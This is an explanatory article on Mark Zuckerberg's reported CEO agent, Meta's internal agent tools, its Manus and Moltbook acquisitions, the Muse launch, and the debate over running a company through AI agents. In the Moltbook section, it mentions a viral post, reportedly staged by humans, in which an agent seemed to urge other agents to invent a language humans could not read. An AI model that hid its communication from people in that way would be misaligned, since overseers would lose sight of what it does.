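# Mark Zuckerberg's AI agent and Meta's attempt to become an AI-native company

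## What the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026

Meta Platforms is the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded it as Facebook in 2004 and is still its chief executive. On 22 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a report by Meghan Bobrowsky on how Zuckerberg and his staff were using artificial intelligence in their own work. Its main news was that Zuckerberg was building a "CEO agent", an AI system to help him do his job. Bobrowsky also described several tools that Meta employees had taken up, some of which could read an employee's files and contact colleagues on their behalf.

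The Journal's article is paywalled, but Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* reproduces long passages of it. The Journal reported that the agent was still in development but already helping Zuckerberg get information faster, for example by retrieving answers he would typically have had to go through layers of people to get. The article's sub-headline, preserved in Ben's Bites' *Sources describe Meta's efforts to build and use internal AI tools*, also describes Zuckerberg's use of the tool in the present tense.

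This account of the agent comes from one unnamed person, whom Bobrowsky describes as familiar with the project, though she had several sources for the employees' tools. Two days later, Zillman (2026) noted in *What Mark Zuckerberg’s AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* that details were scarce and that Meta had not immediately answered a request for comment. The Financial Times mentioned the agent in April, but it credited the Journal and added nothing about how the agent worked, so it hardly counts as a second source.

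No published account names the model behind the CEO agent or the company records it can search. It is also unclear how much of the agent Zuckerberg is building himself. One person told the Financial Times that he was spending five to 10 hours a week coding on various AI projects, according to *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), The Irish Times' full reprint of the article. The article does not specify whether the CEO agent was one of those projects.

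### Agents, chatbots and AI-native companies

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software tools. If a user asks it to arrange a meeting, it will look up two calendars, pick a free hour, send the invitation and check for a reply. Agents and chatbots run on the same kind of language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue it), but a chatbot only answers each message and then waits for the next one. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) makes much the same distinction, saying that agents go beyond chatbots because they can act for a person.

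The only task on record for the CEO agent is getting answers, which a chatbot with retrieval can do. In a typical retrieval set-up, a program cuts documents into short passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages that best match it and gives them to a language model along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. An agent could go further, running a second search when the first doesn't find enough or sending a message to the engineer who would know. Nobody has said publicly which of these Zuckerberg's tool was doing in March, so the word "agent" may describe what he wanted the tool to become.

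The project was part of a wider effort to make Meta "AI-native", a term for companies that design their teams and workflows around AI from the start. Meta was already two decades old, so it could only try to become one. The Decoder's *Meta boss Zuckerberg reportedly builds personal AI agent and plans flatter hierarchies* summarizes the aim as leaner teams and the efficiency of an AI start-up in a company of about 78,000 people. By March, Meta was counting AI use in performance reviews and had set up an engineering organization in which as many as 50 people would report to one manager. Its leaders had also begun Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, a plan for smaller teams working with AI agents, according to later Reuters reporting recounted in Gergely's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*.

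According to Bobrowsky, Zuckerberg wanted everyone inside and outside Meta to have a personal agent eventually, and was starting with himself.

### Second Brain, My Claw and the agents' message board

Second Brain is an internal tool that a Meta employee built on top of Claude, Anthropic's language model. It can index and query project documents, among other uses. An engineer joining a project could, for example, ask it why the team had dropped an earlier design and get an answer from the project's own papers. Bobrowsky describes it as something between a chatbot and an agent. Her sources said it was gaining momentum inside the company but didn't say how many people used it.

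In the internal post announcing Second Brain, its builder wrote that it was "meant to be like an AI chief of staff." A human chief of staff gathers information for an executive, screens requests, follows up on unfinished work and speaks for the boss in meetings. Of these tasks, the Journal describes Second Brain doing only the first. The phrase was the builder's pitch to colleagues, so it is weak evidence of what the software could do.

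My Claw is closer to an agent in the full sense. It has access to an employee's chat logs and work files, and it can contact colleagues or their agents on the employee's behalf. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, adds that such agents run locally on employees' computers and can also read email. The Journal's sources did not describe a particular exchange, but the reported abilities would allow a manager's agent to ask an engineer's agent whether a launch date still holds. The engineer's agent could then look through the engineer's files and reply, perhaps without the engineer typing anything. With Second Brain, the manager would search the project's documents instead.

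The name My Claw suggests a link to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The Irish Times reports that Meta was encouraging employees to use OpenClaw's tools and to design their own agents to automate tasks. But no report establishes that My Claw runs on OpenClaw's code, and Meta has not described how My Claw works.

Some of Bobrowsky's sources also told her about a group on Meta's internal message board where employees' personal agents talk to each other. This is the least detailed part of the record. It includes no count of the agents and no example of a message, and it does not show whether the exchanges got any work done or whether employees had set them up for fun. Bobrowsky describes a company with frequent hackathons and AI tutorials several times a week, where staff were constantly building tools and posting about them, so the group could easily have begun as an experiment. The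 group's existence shows that employees had connected their agents to a common space, but not that Meta coordinated projects that way.

### The purchases of Manus and Moltbook

Meta was also buying agent technology from outside. Bobrowsky mentions two recent deals, and they had very different fates.

Manus is a Singapore-based start-up with Chinese roots that makes a general-purpose agent for carrying out users' tasks. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reported on 30 December that Meta had agreed to buy the company, in a deal valued at more than $2 billion, after about 10 days of talks. Meta planned to keep selling the Manus service. In March 2026, some of the Journal's sources said that Meta was also using the tool internally.

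China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then prohibited the investment in a one-line statement on 27 April and told the parties to withdraw the acquisition (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that from the start of June Manus and its staff could no longer access Meta's internal data systems, and Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. An internal memo told staff to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems and to start no new ones on Manus.

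On 11 August Manus announced its separation from Meta. eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026) adds that Manus would delete data that certain users had generated on or after 29 December 2025, to satisfy regulators in some jurisdictions. By 2 September it was operating independently again under its founding team, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). Manus is the only tool in the March report that Meta is known to have withdrawn from its employees, and it did so for a reason unrelated to how well the tool worked.

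Moltbook is a social network, laid out much like Reddit, where AI agents post and reply to one another. Meta bought it for an undisclosed sum on 10 March 2026, twelve days before the Journal's report. Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. Fortune quotes a Meta statement saying the purchase would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses."

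What Meta gained from buying Moltbook is harder to judge. An AI assistant wrote nearly all of the site's code, and its database was so poorly secured that people could pose as agents. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that human users had staged some of the site's most famous posts, including one in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a language that humans could not read. The site's popularity is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when left to talk among themselves. As of June, Wikiwand's *Moltbook*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, listed the site as active and Meta as its owner. Meta does not appear to have said since then whether or how it has used Moltbook in its employees' tools.

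### What the headlines added

Other outlets retold the Journal's story within days, and some of their headlines greatly overstated what Bobrowsky had reported. The clearest example is ProPakistani's *Mark Zuckerberg is Creating an AI CEO to Replace Him* (2026), whose text describes an agent that helps Zuckerberg find information and doesn't mention replacing him. TweakTown's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI agent to help run Meta* called the agent a digital "co-CEO". A co-CEO shares authority over a company, but the Journal's source didn't describe the agent as having any authority. Nobody has reported that Zuckerberg let the agent approve spending, set priorities or make any other decision in his place.

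A subtler mistake was to treat two tools as one. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an 'AI Chief of Staff'* (Small, 2026) applies an employee's description of Second Brain to the CEO agent in its headline. Readers could conclude that Zuckerberg's personal agent was Second Brain, the Claude-based document tool, which is possible but which no source has reported.

The Next Web's *Meta’s CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026) was more accurate on the main point. It explained that Zuckerberg was speeding up his access to information, not trying to build an agent that makes executive decisions by itself. But it also treated the project as an admission by Meta that information gets lost or delayed on its way up the company. Meta made no such admission. The account of the project came from one unnamed person, and the article added the claim about information flow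 itself.

In September, Fortune ran a commentary by the management scholar Brian Uzzi titled *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*. Uzzi (2026) warns that leaders who use AI to clear workplace bottlenecks may lose the dissent that improves their decisions. This is a serious argument about a risk, but the headline presents it as a fact about Zuckerberg, and the March report does not support that claim.

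A separate Meta project added to the confusion. On 13 April the Financial Times reported that Meta was building an AI likeness of Zuckerberg, an animated character that could talk with employees in his place. Four people told the paper about Meta's work on photorealistic 3D characters, and three of them said the company had recently begun to prioritize one of Zuckerberg. Other details came from a single source each. One person said Zuckerberg was personally helping to train and test the character, which could offer employees conversation and feedback. It was learning from his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on company strategy, so that staff might feel more connected to him.

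According to the Irish Times' text, this effort is separate from the CEO agent and was at an early stage. The CEO agent brings information from the company to Zuckerberg, while the likeness would carry a version of his views to the company. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) describes the agent as assisting him and the likeness as standing in for him. A headline about an AI Zuckerberg would at least have had some basis in the likeness, but the reporting describes only conversation and feedback, with no power to make decisions for the company.

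### The tools by December 2026

Zuckerberg has talked often about personal agents since March, but almost entirely about agents for the public. In July he predicted that billions of people would have one within five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*). On 8 September Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users reach Muse through a chat window, and it works on longer tasks than a typical chatbot, using a virtual machine (in effect a rented computer) in Meta's cloud. It uses models that Meta developed under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

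Zuckerberg described using Muse for personal tasks in an interview for the podcast behind Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that each week his agent suggests something for him to bake with his three-year-old daughter and buys what they need. The agent also watches for mountain permits for an older daughter and reviews footage of his martial arts training. The published accounts of the interview do not mention the CEO agent or any use of Muse to run Meta.

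Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta appears to have commented publicly on the CEO agent since the Journal's report. The agent may have become an early version of Muse or remained a private tool connected to Meta's internal records, or Zuckerberg may have dropped it. A connection with Muse is plausible, since Bobrowsky reported in March that Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal agent and was starting with himself, but no one has reported one.

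It is also unknown whether Second Brain still runs on Claude. Meta had an obvious reason to build on an outside model in March, since it did not release Muse Spark, the first model from its new lab, until 8 April. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Muse Spark had reached version 1.3 by early September, so a replacement was available by then.

The nearest evidence concerns programming tools. In June, Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* reported that Meta had strictly limited how engineers in its applied AI division used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and Meta feared that its rivals' output would leak into its own training data. The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* adds that Meta temporarily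 halted some work with these models. The Next Web (2026) wrote on 30 June that staff were to keep using the outside tools, with more caution, while Meta tried to phase them out. In August, The Information reported that Meta was asking thousands of engineers to use MetaCode, its in-house coding agent, and to submit corrections that would help train its next model.

None of this reporting mentions Second Brain. The worry about distillation applies most directly to engineers who build models, and much less to an employee searching project documents. But Meta pays an outside supplier for Claude whatever the task, so a move to Muse Spark would make sense on cost. Meta has not announced one.

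The most relevant news for My Claw came in the second half of 2026, when Business Insider reported that Meta was moving its internal communications from Google Chat to Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. The Next Web's *Meta is dropping Google Chat for Slack* quotes a memo in which Wang explains the choice: "Slack is the strongest platform available today for agents." Wang cited its conversational interface, its developer tools and the number of other programs that already connect to it. Meta declined to comment. Gergely also says the move is for better "agent interoperability", meaning that agents from different makers can work with one another and with the same software.

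An agent needs access to the chat service to read chat logs and message colleagues, so the choice of Slack suggests that Meta's leaders expected agents to take part regularly in workplace conversations. Meta has published no usage figures for My Claw, and it is not publicly known whether the message-board group where the agents talked to each other still exists.

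## Meta's case for an AI-native company

Nobody at Meta appears to have set out the case for its reorganization as one argument. Zuckerberg and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, made parts of it on the company's 2026 earnings calls, where executives present each quarter's results and take analysts' questions. Zuckerberg added more in an essay in August and in a podcast interview with Alexandr Wang in October. Put together in its strongest form, the case has four premises:

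1. AI lets one able person do work that used to take a team.
2. Layers of staff slow down information and decisions.
3. Companies built around AI from the start will outpace large companies that don't change.
4. Billions of people will soon have personal agents, so a company that learns to work with agents is also learning to build something it can sell.

If all four premises are true, Meta should organize itself around small teams and capable individuals and give everyone an agent, starting with its chief executive. The first two premises describe how Meta works now, so its own records could confirm or refute them, while the other two are predictions.

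### One person doing a team's work

On the 28 January call, Zuckerberg stated the first premise, that single, very talented people are starting to finish projects that used to need big teams (Meta, 2026). He said Meta was responding by investing in AI-native tools, "elevating individual contributors, and flattening teams." At many large companies, people gain pay and influence mainly by managing others, so elevating individual contributors, who manage nobody, would mean rewarding them for what they build.

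Zuckerberg went further on the next call, on 29 April, saying he was seeing more and more cases in which one or two people built in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months, according to the transcript from Meta (2026). If two people finish in one week what would have taken two dozen people two months, they are about 100 times as productive, because the larger team would have put in roughly 200 weeks of work. He didn't name any of the projects in his opening remarks.

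Li gave a much smaller figure for Meta's engineers as a whole. She said in January that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because engineers had adopted coding agents. She said output had risen 80% in a year among the heaviest users of AI coding tools. She did not explain how Meta measures output.

Both claims can be true if the hundredfold cases are rare, but rare cases are a poor guide to how many people the rest of the company needs. Zuckerberg said in January that there was "a big delta" between people who use agents well and people who don't. That is a good reason to reward the first group, but a weaker reason to expect that any small team with agents can replace a larger one.

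In July he was more specific, listing three new apps as he described how AI was helping Meta's teams develop products faster: Instagram Instants, a standalone app for Facebook's groups called Forum, and one for its marketplace called Seller. The transcript from Meta (2026) doesn't record how many people built each app or how long they took. On the same call Li named "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons that expenses were rising. Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a small piece of text. Li didn't say how much of this spending came from employees' own use, but any gain in output per engineer has to be weighed against the cost of the tools.

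Zuckerberg hoped Meta would use the gains to build more, rather than to do the same work with fewer people. Outsiders can check at least part of this. Meta had more than 78,800 employees at the end of 2025 and 66,775 at the end of September 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), and laid off about 8,000 people in between. If the first premise is right, the smaller company should be delivering more than the larger one did.

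### Why fewer layers might help

Meta's executives have said much less in public about the second premise. The remark about "layers of people" came from the Journal's unnamed source. When Zuckerberg talked about flatter teams in January, he said they would let individuals have more impact, but he didn't complain that news reached him slowly. Li came closest in April, when she said that a leaner operating model would let Meta move more quickly and also help offset its heavy investments.

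If Zuckerberg wants to know whether a product will launch on time, he might ask a vice-president, who asks a director, who asks a manager, who asks the engineer, and the answer comes back by the same route. Each step adds delay, and anyone along the way may shorten or soften the answer. Presumably, the agent's appeal is that it can avoid this chain by searching the project's documents, though this works only if the documents contain the answer.

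Small teams also have less to coordinate. A team of 12 has 66 pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, while a team of three has only three. The first premise therefore strongly supports the second. If one person with agents can do a team's work, much of what managers now coordinate will disappear, and some layers of management will no longer be needed. Li described something like this in April, when she said that employees were beginning to manage agents that generate ideas, run experiments and build products.

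Meta could test the premise by comparing how long similar decisions took before and after it flattened its teams. It doesn't appear to have published any such comparison.

### Competing with younger companies

Li has also spoken about competition from companies that were AI-native from the start. Barchart, an investor news site, quotes her as saying that making sure Meta works as efficiently as those companies is "something that I think about a lot." Part of Meta's response was to build a similar organization internally. Maher Saba, who leads the new applied AI organization, which has up to 50 people per manager, told staff in an internal post that Meta was designing it to be "AI native from day one."

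Zuckerberg's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, helps explain why a start-up might now be a more serious rival. He writes that people are starting to be able to realize their ideas without raising money or building large teams. According to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发表AI宣言* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, he also imagines a one-person product studio whose owner comes up with ideas for toys, furniture or clothes, while AI does the work that used to require design, engineering, marketing and operations teams. If starting a business becomes that cheap, being able to pay for big teams will be less of an advantage for a large company, which will still bear the cost of managing them.

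Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg says major advances rarely come from established institutions alone. His examples are the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly and the kid in a garage who thought everyone could have a computer. He is arguing for giving AI to everyone, but the same history is a warning to Meta, which is now an established institution.

Zuckerberg does think Meta has an advantage that start-ups lack. In January he said that people will be able to use agentic tools anywhere, but only a few companies can put what they build in front of billions of users. The most persuasive version of the third premise is therefore that a large company can win if it keeps its reach and adopts a start-up's way of working, but will fall behind if it relies on reach alone.

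Some of this thinking predates the current agents. In April 2025, after a lukewarm reception for Meta's Llama 4 models, Zuckerberg called Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Two days later, Wang followed up with a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg recalling its first principle, that Meta wouldn't need many people and that "talent density is the thing that matters." Talent density means the proportion of exceptional people in a group. The second principle was a willingness to start from scratch.

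Wang went on to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs. His advice was about an AI research lab, where a few scarce experts can largely determine the results, and it didn't depend on agents doing anyone's work. Witman doesn't describe the memo as a plan for the rest of Meta. But by January 2026, Zuckerberg was making a similar argument to investors about the whole company, saying that small groups of very talented people would be enough because they had AI tools.

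The third premise is hard to test because it includes no date for the expected gains. In January, when an analyst asked about timing, Zuckerberg called the trend unmistakable but declined to name a quarter. Meta's own results couldn't settle the matter. A fair test would compare large companies that reorganized around AI with similar ones that did not, over several years.

### Personal agents for billions of people

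On the 29 July call, an analyst said that many people outside Silicon Valley still use AI as little more than a search tool, and asked whether they would catch up. Zuckerberg replied with his best-known prediction, that it was "extremely unlikely" that in five years billions of people would not have a personal agent working towards their goals around the clock.

When he said five years, he added "or whatever period of time you want," so the figure was closer to an example than a deadline. Headlines such as Stanciuc's reported it as a firm limit, which would be July 2031.

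Zuckerberg also expected consumer agents to follow coding agents. He said coding came first partly because programmers are willing to put in the work to make an agent useful. Coding is also entirely digital and what he called "closed loop", meaning roughly that a system can run its code, see whether it works and learn from the result. Other agents still need a lot of fiddling to set up, and they may fail after a promising start. He expected a very large market for the first companies whose agents simply work, and he thought Meta's experience of serving billions of people would help it become one of them.

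Zuckerberg had financial reasons to make this case, though they don't make his prediction wrong. Meta's free cash flow had fallen 91% in the quarter, to $784 million. Stanciuc observes that the prediction is also a business plan, since consumer agents are supposed to bring in enough revenue to justify the spending.

The call came during a wider publicity campaign. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg had published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal the day before, arguing that AI may soon deliver "personal superintelligence to everyone." Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human abilities, and Zuckerberg uses "personal" to mean that each individual would direct it. The August essay developed the idea in about 6,500 words, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (2026).

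In the essay, he argues that people disagree about what makes a good life and that no expert or machine can settle the question for them, so it is better to let everyone direct a capable agent of their own than to leave superintelligence with a few institutions. He expects superintelligence to contribute most through invention, followed by automation, and predicts that employment will grow over time. He had similarly told investors in April that AI would amplify people's abilities and make them more important. On the same call, Li confirmed that Meta planned to reduce its workforce in May.

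The essay supports Meta's internal reorganization only by analogy. Zuckerberg's argument depends on people choosing their own goals, and he promises them agents whose information nobody else can access. An employee's agent at Meta works with the company's files, mostly towards goals the company has set. The agent might make the employee much more capable, but the benefits would come from better work and have little to do with the argument about personal freedom.

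Zuckerberg gave a first indication of demand on the October call about Meta's third-quarter results, when he said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. That is quick growth for a product launched in early September, but even two billion users would be 200 times as many, and people who open an account may not rely on the agent every day. Veiga's report of the call doesn't mention any use of Muse by Meta's own staff.

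### Trying agents at work first

Software companies often have employees use a product before the public does, a practice known as dogfooding. In July, Zuckerberg came close to describing Meta's internal tools this way. He said Meta was building coding and productivity tools partly because it needed versions tuned to its own work, and that it now saw a large opportunity to offer such tools to other businesses. This is the clearest public link between the tools Meta's employees use and the products it sells, but it concerns business customers, and Muse is for consumers.

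The connection with Muse is mainly in how Zuckerberg himself uses his agent. In the August essay, about a month before the launch, he wrote that it "flags interesting information and helps me prototype ideas." This is the closest any of his public statements comes to the Journal's account of the CEO agent. But he didn't say whether the information came from Meta's internal records, and the other uses he listed were personal, such as monitoring his sleep.

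In October he gave more detail on *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of Cheeky Pint, the podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Zuckerberg has cameras in his gym, and his agent watches him practise mixed martial arts and advises him between rounds. To do this, it has to write its own video-processing program, pick out useful frames and respond within a one-minute break. When it took 30 seconds, he told it to go faster. He said he had first tried this with OpenClaw, before Meta had Muse working, and that the task had become something like an "eval", a test of how well an AI system performs.

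It is a good test in some ways, because the task is hard, the time limit is strict, and Zuckerberg can see immediately whether the advice is useful. But the testing was evidently informal. Wang, who is in charge of Meta's models, knew that Zuckerberg used the agent this way, but replied that he hadn't known it was an eval for the product.

In the same conversation, Zuckerberg raised the question of why Meta should build its own models at all. His first reason was that superintelligence would help "run the company better", and he then turned immediately to the skills that Meta's consumer products need.

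Office work could test an agent in ways that a gym cannot. Zuckerberg said in January that much of an agent's value comes from the context it can see, meaning a person's history, interests and relationships. At work, the context is years of project documents and messages, many out of date or contradictory. To find the right answer there, an agent must be able to search a large, untidy private collection, and a consumer agent needs the same skill to deal with someone's email and calendar. Employees can also report mistakes in detail, as Meta asked its engineers to do with its in-house coding agent in August. A chief executive is a demanding first user because his questions range across the whole company.

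Zuckerberg is an unusual user because he can ask the people who built his agent to fix it when it fails. Many of his employees are the kind of technical users who, he said in July, will put up with an agent that takes effort. Success inside Meta would show that an agent is capable, but not that billions of people would find it easy to use. A failure would be more informative, because an agent that Meta's own engineers can't get to work is unlikely to suit anyone else.

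## The case against running a company through AI agents

In its case for AI agents, Meta treats the people between a chief executive and an answer mainly as a source of delay. Critics think some of those people do work that an agent won't replace. In September 2026, Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi, both professors at Northwestern University, argued that a chief executive who relies on an agent may stop hearing disagreement. The same month, Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, described what engineering teams lose when they become very small. Meta's employees had been objecting since the spring that they were training the software that would replace them.

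### Losing disagreement along with delay

Ottino, a former dean of Northwestern's engineering school, and Uzzi accept much of the complaint about slowness. They use "coordination friction" for delays caused by the mechanics of joint work, such as scheduling, documentation, reconciling data and getting approvals. They expect AI to remove much of it, with obvious benefits. But they want to protect "cognitive friction", the resistance between ideas when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence because their assumptions or experience differ.

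Suppose Zuckerberg asks whether an app can launch in June and waits four days for an answer. The delay could be coordination friction, such as a director being on holiday, or cognitive friction, such as the head of privacy arguing with everyone that the app shouldn't launch at all. A company that only measures how long answers take can't tell which it was.

The argument begins with what people add when a question passes through layers of staff. Each person interprets the question and brings a different picture of the business. One may challenge its premise, another may point out an anomaly, and someone else may remember how it went when the company tried the same thing three years ago.

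An agent gathers the information and returns one coherent answer, which the user can easily mistake for an intelligent one. Because it has also learned from the user's earlier questions, prompts and assumptions, it may return the user's existing views in a more persuasive form. Ottino and Uzzi call this "self-referentiality automated at scale." They say chief executives are especially exposed to this because the higher people rise, the more others filter what reaches them. They conclude that an agent may give a chief executive faster access to the company but less contact with the people who would have challenged its assumptions.

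It is unclear how far this applies to Zuckerberg, because little has been reported about his CEO agent, not even whether it remembers his earlier questions. An agent without that memory would mirror him less, although the wording of a question can still steer the answer. The two professors also suggest that their argument may help explain why Meta dropped its most aggressive plans for staff cuts. This seems a stretch, because the internal data they mention concerned how much of the extra code became features for users, and it reveals little about how Zuckerberg gets his information.

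One tension in this argument is that the layers of staff who are supposed to challenge a chief executive also filter what the executive hears. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer until 2022, told a story on the podcast Masters of Scale about staff failing to object. She had told them "No PowerPoint", and as the instruction spread through the organization, people came to believe that it applied to client meetings. She found out only when someone mentioned how hard those meetings had become, and then told employees that they needed to speak up about stupid ideas. This is a single anecdote, and it concerns an instruction going down the hierarchy rather than news coming up, but it shows that a long chain of people doesn't guarantee that anyone will object.

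Ottino and Uzzi do not want leaders to give up AI. They distinguish between a "peacemaker", which smooths over contradictions to produce a coherent answer, and a "sensemaker", which exposes them. A sensemaking assistant, which they compare to a sparring partner, would identify hidden assumptions, look for evidence that doesn't fit, and build the strongest argument against its user's position.

Their remedy is also the best reply to their objection, since a user can instruct an agent to dissent. Zuckerberg could have his agent attach the best opposing case to every answer and name the employees who had argued for something else. In some ways this might work better than asking a vice-president, because the agent has no career to protect and can search for objections in thousands of documents that no executive would have time to read.

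But the user has to want the agent to disagree, even on the days when he feels most certain, and he can switch the disagreement off whenever he likes. A worried vice-president may object without being asked. An agent can also only raise objections that it can work out for itself or find in writing, and the person who remembers the failure of three years ago may never have written it down. *TBM 428*, a newsletter post by cutlefish about AI at work, argues that AI can help when people don't act because they can't see a problem or because the workflow is slow. When they keep quiet out of fear, AI won't fix that by itself and may make the avoidance easier to automate.

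Using several agents might help a little. Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* quotes a researcher who expects AI's long-run value to depend partly on how differently agents "think" from each other. But agents that search the same documents would all miss whatever those documents leave out.

Murray (2024), reviewing a book by the management scholars Robert Sutton and Huggy Rao, describes their advice to apply "good friction" just before costly and irreversible decisions. One method is a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. As a compromise, Zuckerberg could use an agent for quick factual questions and bring in people who disagree before he makes a decision that he can't easily undo. But the agent's earlier answers would still influence which decisions he thought were worth debating.

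An agent serves a chief executive better than a hierarchy does if it more often brings him bad news in time to act on it. Researchers have run experiments on how executives respond to agreeable AI, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of agents and the hierarchy at Meta on this point.

### What very small teams give up

Orosz is concerned with the people who build the products and keep them running. Meta planned to shrink product teams of 10 to 20 specialists to pods of three to five people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder".

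Orosz concedes that a small team can communicate with less effort and decide faster. He thinks the benefits can outweigh the drawbacks when the team's members are very senior, have sound judgment, know their field extremely well and no longer care about growing professionally. Meta could probably find enough such people for some of its pods, but it would struggle to run the whole company that way.

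The first problem he lists is lost knowledge. He says he talked with teams at Meta that lost critical knowledge of their products when the company reassigned their key engineers to labelling data for AI training. An agent can read the code those engineers wrote, but code rarely records why the team rejected the obvious alternative.

Small teams also have little cover for absences. If one person is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment, a team of 15 still has 12 people at work, while a pod of five has two and a pod of three has none.

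The same problem affects on-call work, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts when a system fails, often at night. Orosz says a healthy rota needs at least six engineers. If each shift lasts a week, an engineer in a rota of six is on call about nine weeks a year, compared with about 17 in a rota of three. A pod of five "builders" might well have only three engineers, since the others could be designers or product managers. Pods could share a rota, but then engineers would have to respond to faults in systems they hadn't built.

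Larger teams have some slack, meaning time not committed to urgent work. Engineers can use it to try out ideas, help with recruiting or build something with another team. Orosz expects a team of five or fewer to have almost none. Agents could restore some slack by taking over routine tasks, but a company may fill that time with more work. In August Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff not to use productivity gains from AI as a reason to request leave, The Next Web reports.

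The remaining drawbacks would take longer to appear. Engineers on a larger team work with more colleagues and get more feedback. Orosz thinks they develop better judgment through experience and mentoring than by spending most of their time with AI. A pod of experienced engineers could do excellent work for several years while nobody learned enough to replace them.

These objections don't rule out small teams. Orosz says that engineering teams at start-ups are becoming much smaller, and he mentions a fully remote HR technology company with 70 engineers where a single engineer runs each project, an approach the company says works well. He distinguishes companies that keep their teams small as they grow from a large company that shrinks abruptly. A start-up that has only ever had four engineers on a product has built something that four people can maintain, and all of them know how it works.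 Meta was considering giving much smaller teams responsibility for products that large teams had built, within about a year. Orosz writes that even without the 60% reductions, some teams lost 30% to 40% of their people and struggled to cope.

Abrupt cuts can also change who stays. Orosz argues that large layoffs prompt the best employees to leave for competitors or start their own businesses. If he is right, mass layoffs would be a poor way to achieve the "talent density" that Wang recommended to Zuckerberg, because Meta would not control who quits after the layoffs.

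Some related evidence comes from human resources. In *He'd already lost before he started*, Dunham (2026) interviewed Stacey Harris of Sapient Insights Group, which runs a long-standing survey of HR technology. Harris said that about 15% of the organizations using AI in their HR or workforce processes had adopted it too early, before standardizing those processes, and that their business results had fallen considerably. In her words, "they just sped up really bad processes." This gives Orosz only modest support, because HR differs greatly from software engineering and companies that rush into AI may have other problems.

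The best reply is that small teams spend far less effort on coordination. Dividing a team of 20 into four pods of five cuts the number of pairs of close colleagues from 190 to 40, plus six pairs of pods that have to stay in touch. But Meta could do this without laying anyone off. With all 20 people, the pods could cover for one another and share what they know, which would also reduce several of the problems Orosz describes. Easier coordination is therefore a good argument for small teams, but it doesn't show that one pod can do the work of the original 20 people.

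That depends on whether a pod with agents can match the larger team's output and reliability over a long enough period. Six months of product launches wouldn't be a fair test if nobody had resigned and no old system had failed. A better test would follow pods for at least two years and compare them with similar teams that had kept their full staff.

### Training a possible replacement

Orosz expects employees who survive one round of AI layoffs to start worrying about the next, since an improved model could make more of them redundant. Many people at Meta were already thinking this way in the spring. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes widespread rumours of much bigger cuts and connects them with Zuckerberg's remarks to investors about one talented person doing a big team's work. Employees had good reason to take this apparent promise of efficiency as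 a warning.

Their argument starts from Meta's plan, announced in April, to record US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes as training data for its agents. An internal memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) told staff they could help the models "simply by doing their daily work." Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bosworth described a future where "our agents primarily do the work" and employees direct, review and help them improve. An employee who read both memos could reasonably conclude that the agents would learn the job from the people doing it, and that Meta would then need fewer people.

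Allwork.Space's *Meta employees protest mouse tracking software amid growing unrest* (2026) reports that many employees felt that being tracked amounted to helping design the bots that would replace them. More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the tracking by mid-June, according to Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*. Some may have signed without fearing replacement, since the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* also complains that Meta had provided no completed privacy reviews.

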